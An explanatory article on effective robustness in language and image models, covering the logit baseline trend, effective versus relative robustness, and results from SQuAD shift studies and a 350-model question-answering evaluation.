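# Effective robustness of pretrained language models: out-of-distribution accuracy beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts

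## Separating robustness from accuracy

Effective robustness measures how well a machine-learning model handles data from an unfamiliar source, after adjusting for how well it handles data from a familiar one. The adjustment matters because models that score higher on a familiar test usually score higher on an unfamiliar one too, so a good score on unfamiliar data may mean only that the model is better overall. Computer-vision researchers introduced the measure in 2020, and language-model researchers adopted it soon afterwards.

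### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

A language model is a neural network that predicts words from other words. It learns to do this in pretraining, using enormous amounts of text that needs no labels because it already contains the words to be predicted. In an example from Xiao and Zhu's *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), developers mask "early" and "worm" in the sentence "The early bird catches the worm". The network predicts the missing words from the rest, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (its weights) towards the right answer. BERT, an influential model from Google, learned in this way. GPT-type models learn to predict the next word instead.

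A pretrained model has not yet been adapted to a particular task. Suppose someone wants it to sort comments on a travel website into positive, negative and neutral. One option is fine-tuning, which means adding a small classifier on top of the network and continuing to train on comments with correct labels, so that the weights change to suit the task.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. In Xiao and Zhu's simplest version, the user adds "I'm" to the end of the comment and checks which word the model predicts next; "happy" or "glad" counts as positive. The user can also describe the task in a sentence or two and ask for the label directly. Researchers call prompting zero-shot if the prompt contains no solved examples, and in-context learning if it includes a few comments with their correct labels.

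Many robustness studies use a different task, question answering, in which the model has to find the answer in a passage. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways to fine-tune a model for this task. Span prediction adds an output layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Prompt fine-tuning adds no layer and trains the existing weights to write the answer as text. Both are usually graded by the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. It is the harmonic mean of the share of predicted words that are correct and the share of correct words that the model produced. If the correct answer is "Lake Geneva" and the model answers "Geneva", those shares are 1 and 0.5, and F1 is about 0.67. Below, "accuracy" means any such score between 0 and 1.

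### In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

Developers normally test a model on examples held back from its training data, and the score is called in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that a low error on such a test guarantees performance only on new samples from exactly the same distribution. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the score on the same task with examples from a different distribution. Awadalla and colleagues give the example of one set of questions about Wikipedia articles and another about Amazon product reviews.

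That change from encyclopedia to shopping site is a natural distribution shift, because the examples come from a different source and nobody has tampered with them. In a synthetic shift, the researcher deliberately corrupts existing examples, for instance by adding noise or artificial fog to photographs. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and control, but natural shifts are closer to the conditions in which models are used. However, nobody can specify precisely what has changed in a natural shift.

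The in-distribution (ID) label fits zero-shot prompting badly. A model that answers Wikipedia questions from a prompt with no examples has not been trained on labelled questions of that kind, so the Wikipedia test is not strictly in-distribution for it. Researchers still plot accuracy on that test on the ID axis as a common reference point.

### What a raw OOD score hides

Comparing two models' OOD scores does not reliably show which is more robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two hypothetical models. One scores 0.80 on the standard test and 0.75 on the shifted test, and the other scores 0.90 and 0.76. The second model's OOD accuracy is one point higher, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the tests, while the first model's drops only 5. Taori and colleagues would call the first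 model more robust. ID accuracy confounds the comparison because it raises the OOD score for reasons unrelated to how well a model handles the shift.

Comparing the drops is better but still not right, because the normal size of the drop depends on how accurate the model is. To judge a model, we need to know what an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy would score on the OOD test. Researchers estimate this by running many ordinary models on both tests, plotting OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, and fitting a curve. This curve is the baseline trend, β(x), where x is ID accuracy.

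The points usually fall close to a straight line, but only after both axes have undergone a rescaling. Accuracy cannot go above 1, so a straight line in raw scores can hold only over a limited range. A percentage point is also worth more near the top: going from 90% to 91% removes a tenth of a model's remaining errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes a fiftieth. The logit function deals with both problems by turning an accuracy into the logarithm of its odds:

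logit(x) = ln( x / (1 − x) )

The logit transform turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 80% into 1.39, 90% into 2.20 and 99% into 4.60. The scale has no ceiling, and it stretches the region near 100%. Taori and colleagues used the logit because it gave the best linear fits. Some studies instead use the probit, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which has nearly the same shape.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the resulting baseline as

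β(x) = expit( w · logit(x) + b )

where expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) undoes the logit and returns an ordinary accuracy. An ordinary linear regression supplies w and b. The slope w is the gain in OOD log-odds for each unit of ID log-odds, and b moves the whole line up or down. Effective robustness, ρ, is then the distance of a model f from the baseline:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β( acc_ID(f) )

A model on the line has ρ = 0, however high or low its accuracy.

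### A worked example

In a hypothetical shift, the regression gives w = 1 and b = −0.8. Because the slope is 1, the predicted OOD odds of a correct answer are the ID odds times e^(−0.8), or about 0.449. A model with 80% ID accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which become 1.80 to 1, or 64.25% accuracy. At 90%, the odds are 9 to 1, which become 4.04 to 1, or 80.17%.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop | Baseline predicts | ρ |
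|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 10 | 64.25% | +5.75 |
| B | 90% | 78% | 12 | 80.17% | −2.17 |
| C | 80% | 68% | 12 | 64.25% | +3.75 |

Model B scores 8 points higher than model A on the OOD test, but its effective robustness is negative because an ordinary model with B's ID accuracy would have scored about 2 points higher still. The drop from ID to OOD accuracy is a poor measure of robustness because the normal drop depends on ID accuracy. Models B and C both lose 12 points, which is more than the normal 9.8 points at B's ID accuracy of 90% but less than the normal 15.75 points at C's 80%.

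Equal values of ρ are not quite comparable between models with very different accuracies, because the line is straight on the logit scale while ρ is in percentage points. Moving a model from the line to 0.25 above it on the logit scale adds 5.5 points at 80% ID accuracy, but only 3.7 at 90%.

### Why positive ρ is not enough

Anyone who cared only about results on this OOD data would still choose model B. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) keeps effective robustness apart from absolute OOD accuracy for this reason, and asks of an ideal model that it have both. A technique can raise ρ simply by wrecking ID accuracy faster than OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore pair ρ with relative robustness, τ, which compares a model f′ that has undergone some intervention with the same model f before it:

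τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f)

If the intervention had turned model B into model A, ρ would have risen from −2.17 to +5.75, but τ would have been −8. The model would have gained effective robustness while getting more OOD questions wrong. If longer training instead moves an ordinary model up the line, from 80% to 90% ID accuracy, τ is almost +16. That gain is worthwhile, but ρ stays at zero because the line predicts the same OOD accuracy for any model with 90% ID accuracy. A useful robustness intervention needs both ρ and τ to be positive.

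Failures of this kind occur in real data. Taori and colleagues tested image classifiers on short runs of near-identical video frames, counting an answer as correct only if the classifier got every frame in the run right. On one such test, variants of a standard network (ResNet-50) that had undergone adversarial training, meaning training on images an algorithm has altered to fool the classifier, had an average ρ of 4.3 points but an average τ of −8.5. A more extreme case is a ResNet-50 trained on artificially blurred photographs, which scores only 31.9% on the standard test and has a ρ of 1.3 on a newly collected version of that test. A far larger network trained on a billion Instagram images has the same ρ but is clearly better, scoring 85.4% on the standard test. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), which applied both measures to image models with few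 training examples, found that interventions often failed to improve ρ and τ together.

### The image study that introduced the measure

By 2020 researchers had many techniques for making image classifiers withstand synthetic damage, but hardly anyone knew whether these helped with natural shifts. Taori and colleagues designed ρ to find out. They tested 204 models under 213 conditions. All the models classified photographs into the categories of ImageNet, then the standard benchmark in the field.

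The baseline includes only the 78 models trained on the standard ImageNet training set alone, with no special attention to robustness. Including the others would have pulled the line towards them and hidden part of the effect under study. On ImageNetV2, a new test set built by repeating the original collection procedure, the fit was almost perfect, with an r² (the share of variation in OOD scores that the line explains) of 1.00 after rounding. It was 0.95 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 0.83 on one set of video frames whose categories matched ImageNet's poorly. Miller and colleagues later found similar lines for several other image tasks, but not for all.

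A line below the diagonal could mean that the new test is harder or has worse labels. But people score about equally well on ImageNetV2 and the original, which suggests that the drop there comes from the models rather than the test.

Most of the 86 models with a robustness intervention sat on or near the line. Robustness to synthetic image changes was also a poor predictor of ρ on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Training on larger and more diverse data was the main intervention that raised models above the line, but the gains were small and inconsistent. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of the usual 1,000 had a ρ of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and several networks trained on the billion Instagram images had a ρ of about 1.5. But a network trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million images, had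 a ρ of −0.23, while another that used the same collection with a different method and architecture had a ρ of 1.1. That last model, among the best in the study, still lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the baseline.

So volume alone does not explain the exception. In separate experiments, Taori and colleagues also cut the ImageNet training set to as little as 1/32 of the images per category and to as few as 125 categories. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the same line. They guessed that the diversity or quality of the labels might matter, but the experiment could not test this, because a random subset of ImageNet contains the same kind of data as the full set. All of these models date from 2020 or earlier, and the numbers are now of historical interest, though the method has lasted better.

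### What ρ leaves open

Statistically, ρ is a residual, the model's OOD score minus the score the baseline predicts. A positive residual can have several explanations, some of which have little to do with robustness in the everyday sense.

A positive ρ can be due to chance. On a test of 1,109 images, the size of one of the video sets, a classifier with 70% accuracy has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way, and many of the values of ρ in the image study are smaller than that. Another possibility is that the model's training data already covered the supposedly unfamiliar test data. CLIP, a 2021 model that learned from 400 million captioned images and can classify pictures zero-shot, showed far more effective robustness than earlier image models. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, is cautious about the reason. It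 describes CLIP as an attempt to get around the problem of unfamiliar data by training on data so varied that every test is effectively in-distribution. CLIP lost its advantage on the handwritten digits of MNIST, an old and easy benchmark that resembled almost nothing in its training set. It scored 88%, worse than logistic regression on the raw pixels. Shi and colleagues show that a poor match between a model's training data and the reference test can also inflate ρ, because it lowers the score used to calculate the baseline prediction.

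### The question for language models

Pretrained language models had a reputation for robustness before anyone measured their ρ systematically. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) lists pretraining as an effective way to improve OOD robustness, and suggests that large and diverse text helps a model generalise from the few training examples that contradict a misleading pattern. It also credits larger models, more fine-tuning data and longer fine-tuning with improving robustness. Each of these can also raise ID accuracy, so it remains an open question how much of the benefit is left at equal ID accuracy, and which of these choices produce it.

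Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, ask whether, of two models with the same ID accuracy, the one that needed fewer ID training examples does better on OOD data. There is good reason to expect that it would. In SNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The word "cat" is correlated with contradiction in SNLI only because of how people wrote the examples, so the correlation is useless on other data. A model that never sees "cat" during fine-tuning cannot learn this correlation there, and a model under zero-shot prompting has no fine-tuning from which to learn any such correlation. By this argument, prompting should yield the highest ρ. It may also yield a lower ID score, so τ, or at least the plain OOD score, must be considered too.

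*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) studies natural shifts by building 192 pairs of ID and OOD data from real users' prompts and evaluating 81 fine-tuned models on them. It compares each model with one fine-tuned on the OOD data, which measures how much the shift lowers performance rather than whether a model's OOD accuracy exceeds what its ID accuracy predicts.

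When a study does use a trend, the result depends on which models the trend is fit to. The image baseline was fit to networks trained only on ImageNet, so a positive ρ there could be evidence that extra data helps. Awadalla and colleagues fit theirs to fully fine-tuned language models, nearly all of them pretrained, and those models average a ρ of about zero by construction. A positive ρ against that baseline means that some way of using a pretrained model gives higher OOD accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning at the same ID accuracy. It cannot show that pretraining itself made the difference, because that would require a comparison with models that were not pretrained.

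## SQuAD leaderboard models on four new test sets

The leaderboard of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) allows such a comparison. It has models both with and without pretraining, because researchers began submitting them in 2016, two years before BERT appeared. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested over 100 of these models on four new sets of questions. (John Miller, the first author, also led *Accuracy on the Line* a year later.)

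### How SQuAD works

Each SQuAD question comes with a passage, and the answer is always a stretch of words in that passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) built the dataset from 536 articles drawn at random from the 10,000 highest-ranked in English Wikipedia. They paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions about each paragraph in their own words and to highlight the answers. They then collected at least two more answers to each development and test question.

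A model's answer can match any of several reference answers. The scoring script computes F1 against each reference, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and keeps the highest value. The model's score is the average of these values over all questions, on a scale from 0 to 100. A stricter measure, exact match, gives credit only for an answer identical to one of the references.

SQuAD's creators never published the test set, so researchers had to upload a working model to a platform called CodaLab to appear on the leaderboard. This let Miller and colleagues run the submissions with their original weights and settings. The models they collected had SQuAD scores ranging from 54.7 for UnsupervisedQA to 95.1 for XLNet, a 2019 model pretrained on much more text than BERT.

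### Changing only the text

Other researchers had already tested SQuAD models on different question-answering datasets. But those datasets also had different question writers, who often worked with different instructions and a different interface, so the text was not the only thing that changed. Even human scores differ by 10 F1 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, a dataset about CNN articles, so a model's lower score on NewsQA is hard to interpret.

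Miller and colleagues repeated SQuAD's collection process on new text, using the original code where they could get it. They kept the same instructions, interface, required qualifications and time per task, and adjusted the hourly pay for inflation.

| Test set | Source of the passages | Articles, posts or reviews | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | SQuAD's list of 10,000 articles, in their mid-2016 versions | 48 | 7,938 |
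| New York Times | Articles from 2015 | 797 | 10,065 |
| Reddit | Posts from January 2016 | 1,969 | 9,803 |
| Amazon | Reviews of home and kitchen products | 1,909 | 9,885 |

They also selected passages to match SQuAD's in length, which meant joining some of the newspaper's short paragraphs. The questions are the same simple kind as SQuAD's. For example, one New York Times passage mentions the Kennedys' "11 kids", and a worker asked how many kids Robert F. Kennedy had.

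The process still differed from the original in two ways. The researchers hired workers directly through Amazon Mechanical Turk because the old crowdsourcing platform had closed, and each task covered at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article. The test sets are public, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, lists them as SquadShifts.

### Three reasons a score can fall

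A model could do worse on a new test set for reasons that have nothing to do with the change of text. Let S be the original test set, drawn from a distribution D, and S′ the new one, drawn from D′. If L is the model's loss (its error, for instance 100 minus F1), the difference between the two tests splits into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first part is the adaptivity gap. Developers had spent years choosing models partly by their SQuAD scores, so those scores might be higher than the same models would get on new questions from D. The second part, the distribution gap, is the effect of moving from D to D′, and it is the part that matters for robustness. The third, the generalization gap, comes from random variation in sampling S′. It is small here because the new Wikipedia set has 7,938 questions, which gives an average margin of error of ±0.6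 F1.

The new Wikipedia set measures the adaptivity gap, since its text comes from the same source as SQuAD's. Models scored on average 1.5 F1 points lower on it than on SQuAD, and 95% of them were within 2.7 points of their SQuAD score. The relationship between the two scores stays linear up to the best models. If developers had been overfitting to the leaderboard, later models would have improved on SQuAD while levelling off on the new questions. The result also shows that the small changes in procedure hardly affected scores, so the much larger drops on Reddit and Amazon must come from the text.

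### The drops and the trend lines

| Test set | Mean model drop (F1) | Mean human drop (F1) | Slope | R² | Probit slope | Probit R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

SQuAD scores predict scores on all four test sets well, even on Amazon, where the average model loses 17.4 points. The probit scale improves the fit on Reddit and on Amazon, where R² rises from 0.89 to 0.94. It makes almost no difference on the other two sets, where scores are close to those on SQuAD.

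The scale also changes the slopes. On raw scores, each extra point on SQuAD goes with 1.36 extra points on Amazon, and the drop shrinks from 21.0 points for BiDAF, an old model, to 9.2 for one of the best XLNet variants. Some narrowing is normal this close to the maximum score, so the smaller drop does not by itself show that newer models are more robust. On the probit scale, the Amazon slope is 0.95, and all four slopes are below 1.

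For comparison, Miller and colleagues ran the same models on an adversarial version of SQuAD, in which a program adds a misleading sentence to each passage. Plotted against ordinary SQuAD scores, the adversarial scores still roughly followed a line, but with an R² of only 0.73, or 0.82 on the probit scale. A model's accuracy on ordinary SQuAD therefore predicts its accuracy on product reviews better than it predicts its accuracy on the adversarial version.

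### The human baseline

Three of the paper's authors also took the tests. Each practised on 500 training questions, checking the answers, then answered about 1,000 questions from each new test set and from SQuAD's development set. This baseline is more demanding than the one in the original SQuAD paper. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) concede in *Know What You Don't Know* that the original figure came from one person's performance and probably underestimates human accuracy.

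The authors averaged 95.1 F1 on SQuAD, the same as XLNet. They lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia questions, 0.1 on the New York Times, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon, and they beat every leaderboard model on the last three. The Wikipedia loss is almost as large as the losses on Reddit and Amazon, so most of the drop in human scores seems to come from the new questions or their reference answers, and very little from the change of text.

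The human scores rule out one explanation, that the Reddit and Amazon questions are unanswerable or have bad answer keys. They are weaker evidence that people handle unfamiliar text better than models do, because the three authors had presumably read many forum posts and product reviews before the study, whereas most of the models had learned question answering only from Wikipedia.

### Failed explanations

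Miller and colleagues next looked for a measurable property of the new questions that would explain the drops. They sorted SQuAD questions into categories, computed each model's F1 in every category, and reweighted those scores to match the mix of categories in the new test set. For example, if a model scores 100 on one type of answer and 75 on another, its overall score is 87.5 when the two types are equally common. If the new test set has 30% of the first type and 70% of the second, the predicted score is 82.5.

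They tried this first with answer types such as numbers, people and adjective phrases. The New York Times set has more answers that are people, and Amazon has more adjective phrases. But the changed mix of answer types predicts a loss of only 2 to 3 points on Reddit, where the actual loss was 14.0. Syntactic divergence, which measures how differently the question and the answer sentence are built, predicts a loss of 1.9 points.

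The researchers labelled 192 questions from each set by hand according to the reasoning they required. In SQuAD, 8.3% of the questions needed world knowledge to connect their wording with that of the passage, compared with 20.3% on Reddit and 18.8% on Amazon. But reweighting by these reasoning categories explained virtually none of the drop. Small differences in the number of words and sentences per paragraph did not explain it either.

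To test whether bad questions contributed to the drops, the researchers manually removed malformed questions and wrong answers from part of the Amazon set. Model scores on the cleaned set were 0.09 points lower on average. Drops were proportionally smaller on questions where all the crowdworkers gave the same answer, which suggests that ambiguity or difficulty plays a role.

Reweighting treats each category of question as equally hard in every test set, so it can only detect a change in the mix of questions. If a question about a number is harder to answer from a rambling Reddit post than from an encyclopedia article, reweighting would not detect the difference. Many explanations involving the style of the text therefore remain possible, and the paper ends with the question of why models do so well on the New York Times and so much worse on Reddit and Amazon.

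### A worked example from the Amazon results

The Amazon results include models that use pretraining to different degrees. BiDAF, from 2016, has no pretrained language model. A later version adds ELMo, a 2018 technique that gives the network word representations from a pretrained language model. BERT-Large and the two XLNet models are pretrained throughout and then fine-tuned.

The line through BiDAF and BERT-Large on the logit scale has a slope w of about 0.90 and an intercept b of about −0.85. The ELMo model's SQuAD score of 85.9 has a logit of 1.81, so the line predicts an Amazon logit of 0.90 × 1.81 − 0.85 ≈ 0.78, which is a score of about 68.5.

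| Model | SQuAD | Amazon | Line predicts | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 0 (by construction) |
| BiDAF + self-attention + ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 68.5 | +0.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 0 (by construction) |
| XLNET-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 85.6 | +0.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 86.0 | −4.3 |

This illustration uses two points, while the paper's fit uses all the models. Still, the ELMo model and XLNET-123 fall almost exactly on the line, and the difference of 0.7 is within the ELMo model's margin of error.

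The exception is XLNet, which tops the SQuAD leaderboard but is 4.3 points below the line on Amazon. On the New York Times, its score falls from 95.1 to 84.4, and its exact match score drops by about 40 points. Miller and colleagues found that unusual punctuation characters were not the cause. XLNET-123, a variant of the same model, scores 92.8 on the New York Times, so the problem is probably specific to the top XLNet submission and not due to XLNet's pretraining.

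### What pretraining did to the scores

The two-point line is a weak test of pretraining because one of its points is a pretrained model, so it would hide any general advantage of BERT over BiDAF. A fairer check is to compare the ELMo model with a very similar network on the leaderboard that doesn't use ELMo. The ELMo model scores 4.9 points higher on SQuAD (85.9 against 81.0), 5.2 higher on the New York Times (82.7 against 77.5) and 6.8 higher on Reddit (72.6 against 65.8). The slopes of the fitted lines predict gains of 5.0 on the New York Times and 5.8 on Reddit. Relative robustness (τ) is therefore 5 to 7 points higher with ELMo, but effective robustness (ρ) is only 0.2 higher on the New York Times and 1.0 higher on Reddit, and each score has a margin of error of about 0.8.

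Pretraining raised scores on SQuAD and on the new text together, largely along one trend. This is a great practical benefit, but mostly not effective robustness. The researchers could have missed a modest effect because they fitted their lines to models with and without pretraining together, and pretrained models hold nearly all the top places. If pretraining did give extra out-of-distribution accuracy, part of it would make the line steeper instead of putting points above it.

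### Models trained on six datasets

Fine-tuning on more varied data might lift models above the line, even if pretraining only moves them along it. Miller and colleagues tested this with five models from the 2019 Machine Reading for Question Answering (MRQA) competition, described in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019). Ten teams trained models on the same six datasets: SQuAD, NewsQA, two sets of trivia questions, a set of questions that require combining facts, and a set of real Google searches. The organisers then scored the models on twelve other datasets, and also found a very strong correlation between scores on familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

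Delphi, Apple's entry, was the best of the five models. It scored 88.0 on Reddit and 87.7 on Amazon, higher than any leaderboard model and well above the trend line, but more than 4 points below the human average. Miller and colleagues report that many of the other models trained on the extra data showed little or no improvement in robustness.

That conclusion may slightly overrate Delphi and underrate the other four models. The researchers compared the five models with a straight line through raw scores, and such a line tends to be too low at the top of the range, where Delphi is. An alternative is to compare each model with the leaderboard model whose SQuAD score is closest.

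| Model trained on six datasets | SQuAD | Reddit | Closest leaderboard model | SQuAD | Reddit | Difference on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 94.7 | 88.0 | SpanBERT | 94.6 | 85.4 | +2.6 |
| BERT-cased-whole-word | 93.4 | 84.0 | Tuned BERT-1seq Large | 93.3 | 82.2 | +1.8 |
| BERT-Large + adversarial training | 88.6 | 76.8 | Reinforced Mnemonic Reader (ensemble) | 88.5 | 74.2 | +2.6 |
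| HierAtt | 87.8 | 77.4 | BERT-Compound | 87.8 | 74.8 | +2.6 |
| BERT-Multi-Finetune | 87.7 | 77.7 | BERT-Compound | 87.8 | 74.8 | +2.9 |

All five score 2 or 3 points above their neighbours, so Delphi's lead is not unusual. The differences between the rows mean little because a single neighbour is a rough baseline. The benefit is also less consistent elsewhere. On Amazon, BERT-cased-whole-word leads its neighbour by only 0.4 points. Still, the table fits a modest gain from varied training data better than it fits one exceptional model.

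Delphi's high absolute scores have several possible causes besides the data. Longpre, Lu and colleagues built it on the large version of XLNet (*An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering*, 2019), while the other four models use BERT. Fisch and colleagues report that the competition's top three systems all used XLNet, and they credit XLNet with a significant gain on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

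Delphi's developers also changed how the model learns from long passages. Such models read a long passage in overlapping chunks, and 47% of the chunks in the six datasets do not contain the answer. Developers usually discard these chunks before training, but Longpre and colleagues kept them and taught the model to abstain when a chunk lacks the answer. This raised the F1 of a smaller XLNet model from 59.6 to 61.2 on unfamiliar datasets and from 74.9 to 79.2 on the familiar ones. Training on all six datasets also helped in their experiments with BERT, but paraphrasing the training examples by translating them into German and back did not help.

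### Comparing drops without a baseline

In the same year, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion about pretraining. (Transformers are the type of network behind BERT and its successors.) They compared older models with pretrained ones on seven datasets and found that the pretrained ones often lost much less on unfamiliar data. On one test of sentence similarity, an older network lost over 35 points while RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained on more text, lost nothing. However, they did not fit a baseline, so their comparison does not adjust for ID accuracy or for the difficulty of the second test. On their reading-comprehension data, most models trained on Daily Mail articles scored higher on CNN articles, apparently because the CNN questions were easier. Hendrycks and colleagues reject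 the idea that pretrained models are simply more accurate, and some of their results support them. Among models trained on IMDb film reviews, an older network had 91.0% ID accuracy and a BERT model had 91.8%, but on reviews from another source they scored 83.0% and 87.6%. The small difference in ID accuracy does not easily explain that gap, so pretraining may well produce effective robustness on some tasks even though it produced little on SQuAD. Pretraining does not help under all conditions, though. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models and found the pretrained ones less robust than older ones when part of the data was noisy.

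## More than 350 question-answering models on 16 datasets

Nearly all the leaderboard models had been fine-tuned on the full SQuAD training set, so they could not show whether prompting or fine-tuning on fewer examples leaves a model more robust. Awadalla and colleagues tested this in 2022 with over 350 models on 16 datasets. They found that most choices, including the type of network and the fine-tuning technique, had no visible effect on effective robustness (ρ). Prompting raised it, as did prompt fine-tuning on a few examples.

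### Models and test sets

The models are all transformers, with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. They come from eleven families of pretrained networks, with three kinds of architecture. Encoder-only models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, process the whole passage at once and are better suited to labeling text than to generating it. Decoder-only models, such as GPT-2 and OPT, process text from left to right and generate one word at a time. Encoder-decoder models, such as T5 and BART, combine the two. Each combination of network and training method counts as a separate model, so the study has far fewer than 350 independently pretrained networks.

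The ID test is SQuAD's development set, with 10,570 questions. Four of the 15 OOD tests are the sets from the leaderboard study (new Wikipedia, New York Times, Reddit and Amazon). The other eleven come from the MRQA competition, for which Fisch and colleagues converted existing datasets to a common format.

| Test set | Questions | Material | Average passage (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 4,212 | CNN articles | 599 |
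| TriviaQA | 7,785 | Trivia questions with web search results | 784 |
| SearchQA | 16,980 | *Jeopardy!* questions with Google snippets | 749 |
| HotpotQA | 5,904 | Wikipedia questions that combine two paragraphs | 232 |
| NaturalQuestions | 12,836 | Google queries with Wikipedia passages | 153 |
| BioASQ | 1,504 | Medical abstracts | 248 |
| DROP | 1,503 | Wikipedia questions about quantities | 243 |
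| DuoRC | 1,501 | Film plots | 681 |
| RACE | 674 | English exams from China | 349 |
| RelationExtraction | 2,948 | Template questions about Wikipedia sentences | 30 |
| TextbookQA | 1,503 | Middle-school science textbooks | 657 |

The average SQuAD passage has 137 tokens (words or parts of words), so most of these tests involve much more reading.

In the common format, every answer is a stretch of words in the passage, and no passage exceeds 800 tokens. Some datasets needed heavy editing to fit. RACE and TextbookQA were multiple-choice tests, so Fisch and colleagues removed the wrong options and kept only the questions whose correct answer appeared in the passage. They also excluded DROP questions whose answer is a number that does not appear in the text.

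The eleven MRQA shifts are less controlled than the four from the leaderboard study, because the question writers, question style and passage length also change. DROP uses Wikipedia passages, as SQuAD does, but its questions are of a different kind. The baseline accounts for differences in difficulty, because ordinary models are tested on the same harder task.

The main OOD score is a model's average F1 across the 15 datasets, so RACE's 674 questions count as much as SearchQA's 16,980. Awadalla and colleagues fitted the baseline trend on the logit scale, using models fine-tuned on the whole SQuAD training set.

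### Ways of adapting a model

| Method | What training changes | SQuAD examples |
|---|---|---|
| Span prediction | All weights and a new output layer | Full training set, or 16 to 1,024 |
| Prompt fine-tuning | All weights | Full training set, or 16 to 1,024 |
| Adapters, prefix tuning, LoRA | A small share of the parameters | Full training set |
| RXF, FreeLB | All weights, with disturbed inputs | Full training set |
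| In-context learning | Nothing | 1 or 4, in the prompt |
| Zero-shot prompting | Nothing | None |

Span prediction was the standard method in 2022. In the full version, the researchers trained each model for two passes through the SQuAD data.

For prompt fine-tuning of GPT-type models, they turned each training example into a single text with the passage first, then the question, then the answer. In one example, the passage is about student media at Notre Dame, the question is how many student newspapers the university has, and the answer is "three". Training adjusts the weights according to how well the model predicts the answer. They tried two versions with T5 and BART. In one, the model fills in a gap where the answer should be, which resembles its pretraining. In the other, it generates the answer from the passage and question.

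Adapters, prefix tuning and LoRA are parameter-efficient methods, which freeze most or all of the original network. Adapters add small trainable layers between the existing ones. Prefix tuning trains a few vectors that the network processes before the input, and LoRA trains small matrices that modify the existing weight matrices. There was reason to hope these methods would preserve robustness, because they leave most of what the model learned in pretraining untouched.

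RXF and FreeLB are meant to increase robustness directly. During training, both slightly change the numbers that represent the input words, so that the model learns to give stable answers. RXF adds random noise, while FreeLB looks for changes that increase the model's error.

In-context learning and zero-shot prompting use the same text format as prompt fine-tuning, but the text stops before the last answer, which the model has to generate. The researchers ran each few-shot and in-context experiment three times with different random examples, except with the largest model, OPT-175B, which they ran once with one example and once with four.

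### Choices that left models on the trend

Almost all the models scored lower on the OOD tests than on SQuAD, and the drop was larger for the models with the best SQuAD scores, all of which were fully fine-tuned.

Architecture made no difference to ρ. Encoder-only, decoder-only and encoder-decoder models all fell on the same line when they used span prediction. The families also differ in their pretraining text, as Awadalla and colleagues acknowledge, so poor text could hide the benefit of a good architecture. But the two effects would have to cancel out in family after family, which seems unlikely if either is large.

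To study model size separately, they compared models within the BERT series and within the GPT-2 series, since models in a series share an architecture and pretraining text. Size was not strongly correlated with ρ. Larger models usually have higher accuracy on both SQuAD and the other datasets, which moves them along the line rather than above it. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of OPT-175B's, so the comparison does not test whether fine-tuned models of OPT-175B's size would also stay on the line.

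The parameter-efficient methods were about as robust as training all the weights. If fine-tuning made models less robust than prompting because it overwrites many pretrained weights, freezing those weights should have helped. The result fits better with the idea that models learn patterns specific to the SQuAD examples, which they can do even with few trainable parameters.

RXF and FreeLB, which the researchers used only with encoder-only models, did not noticeably raise ρ either. The researchers suggest that the methods' earlier successes may not carry over because previous tests did not cover question answering. Another possible reason is that the methods protect against small changes to the input, whereas an Amazon review differs from an encyclopedia article in much larger ways. Most techniques for making image classifiers handle artificially corrupted images also failed on natural shifts.

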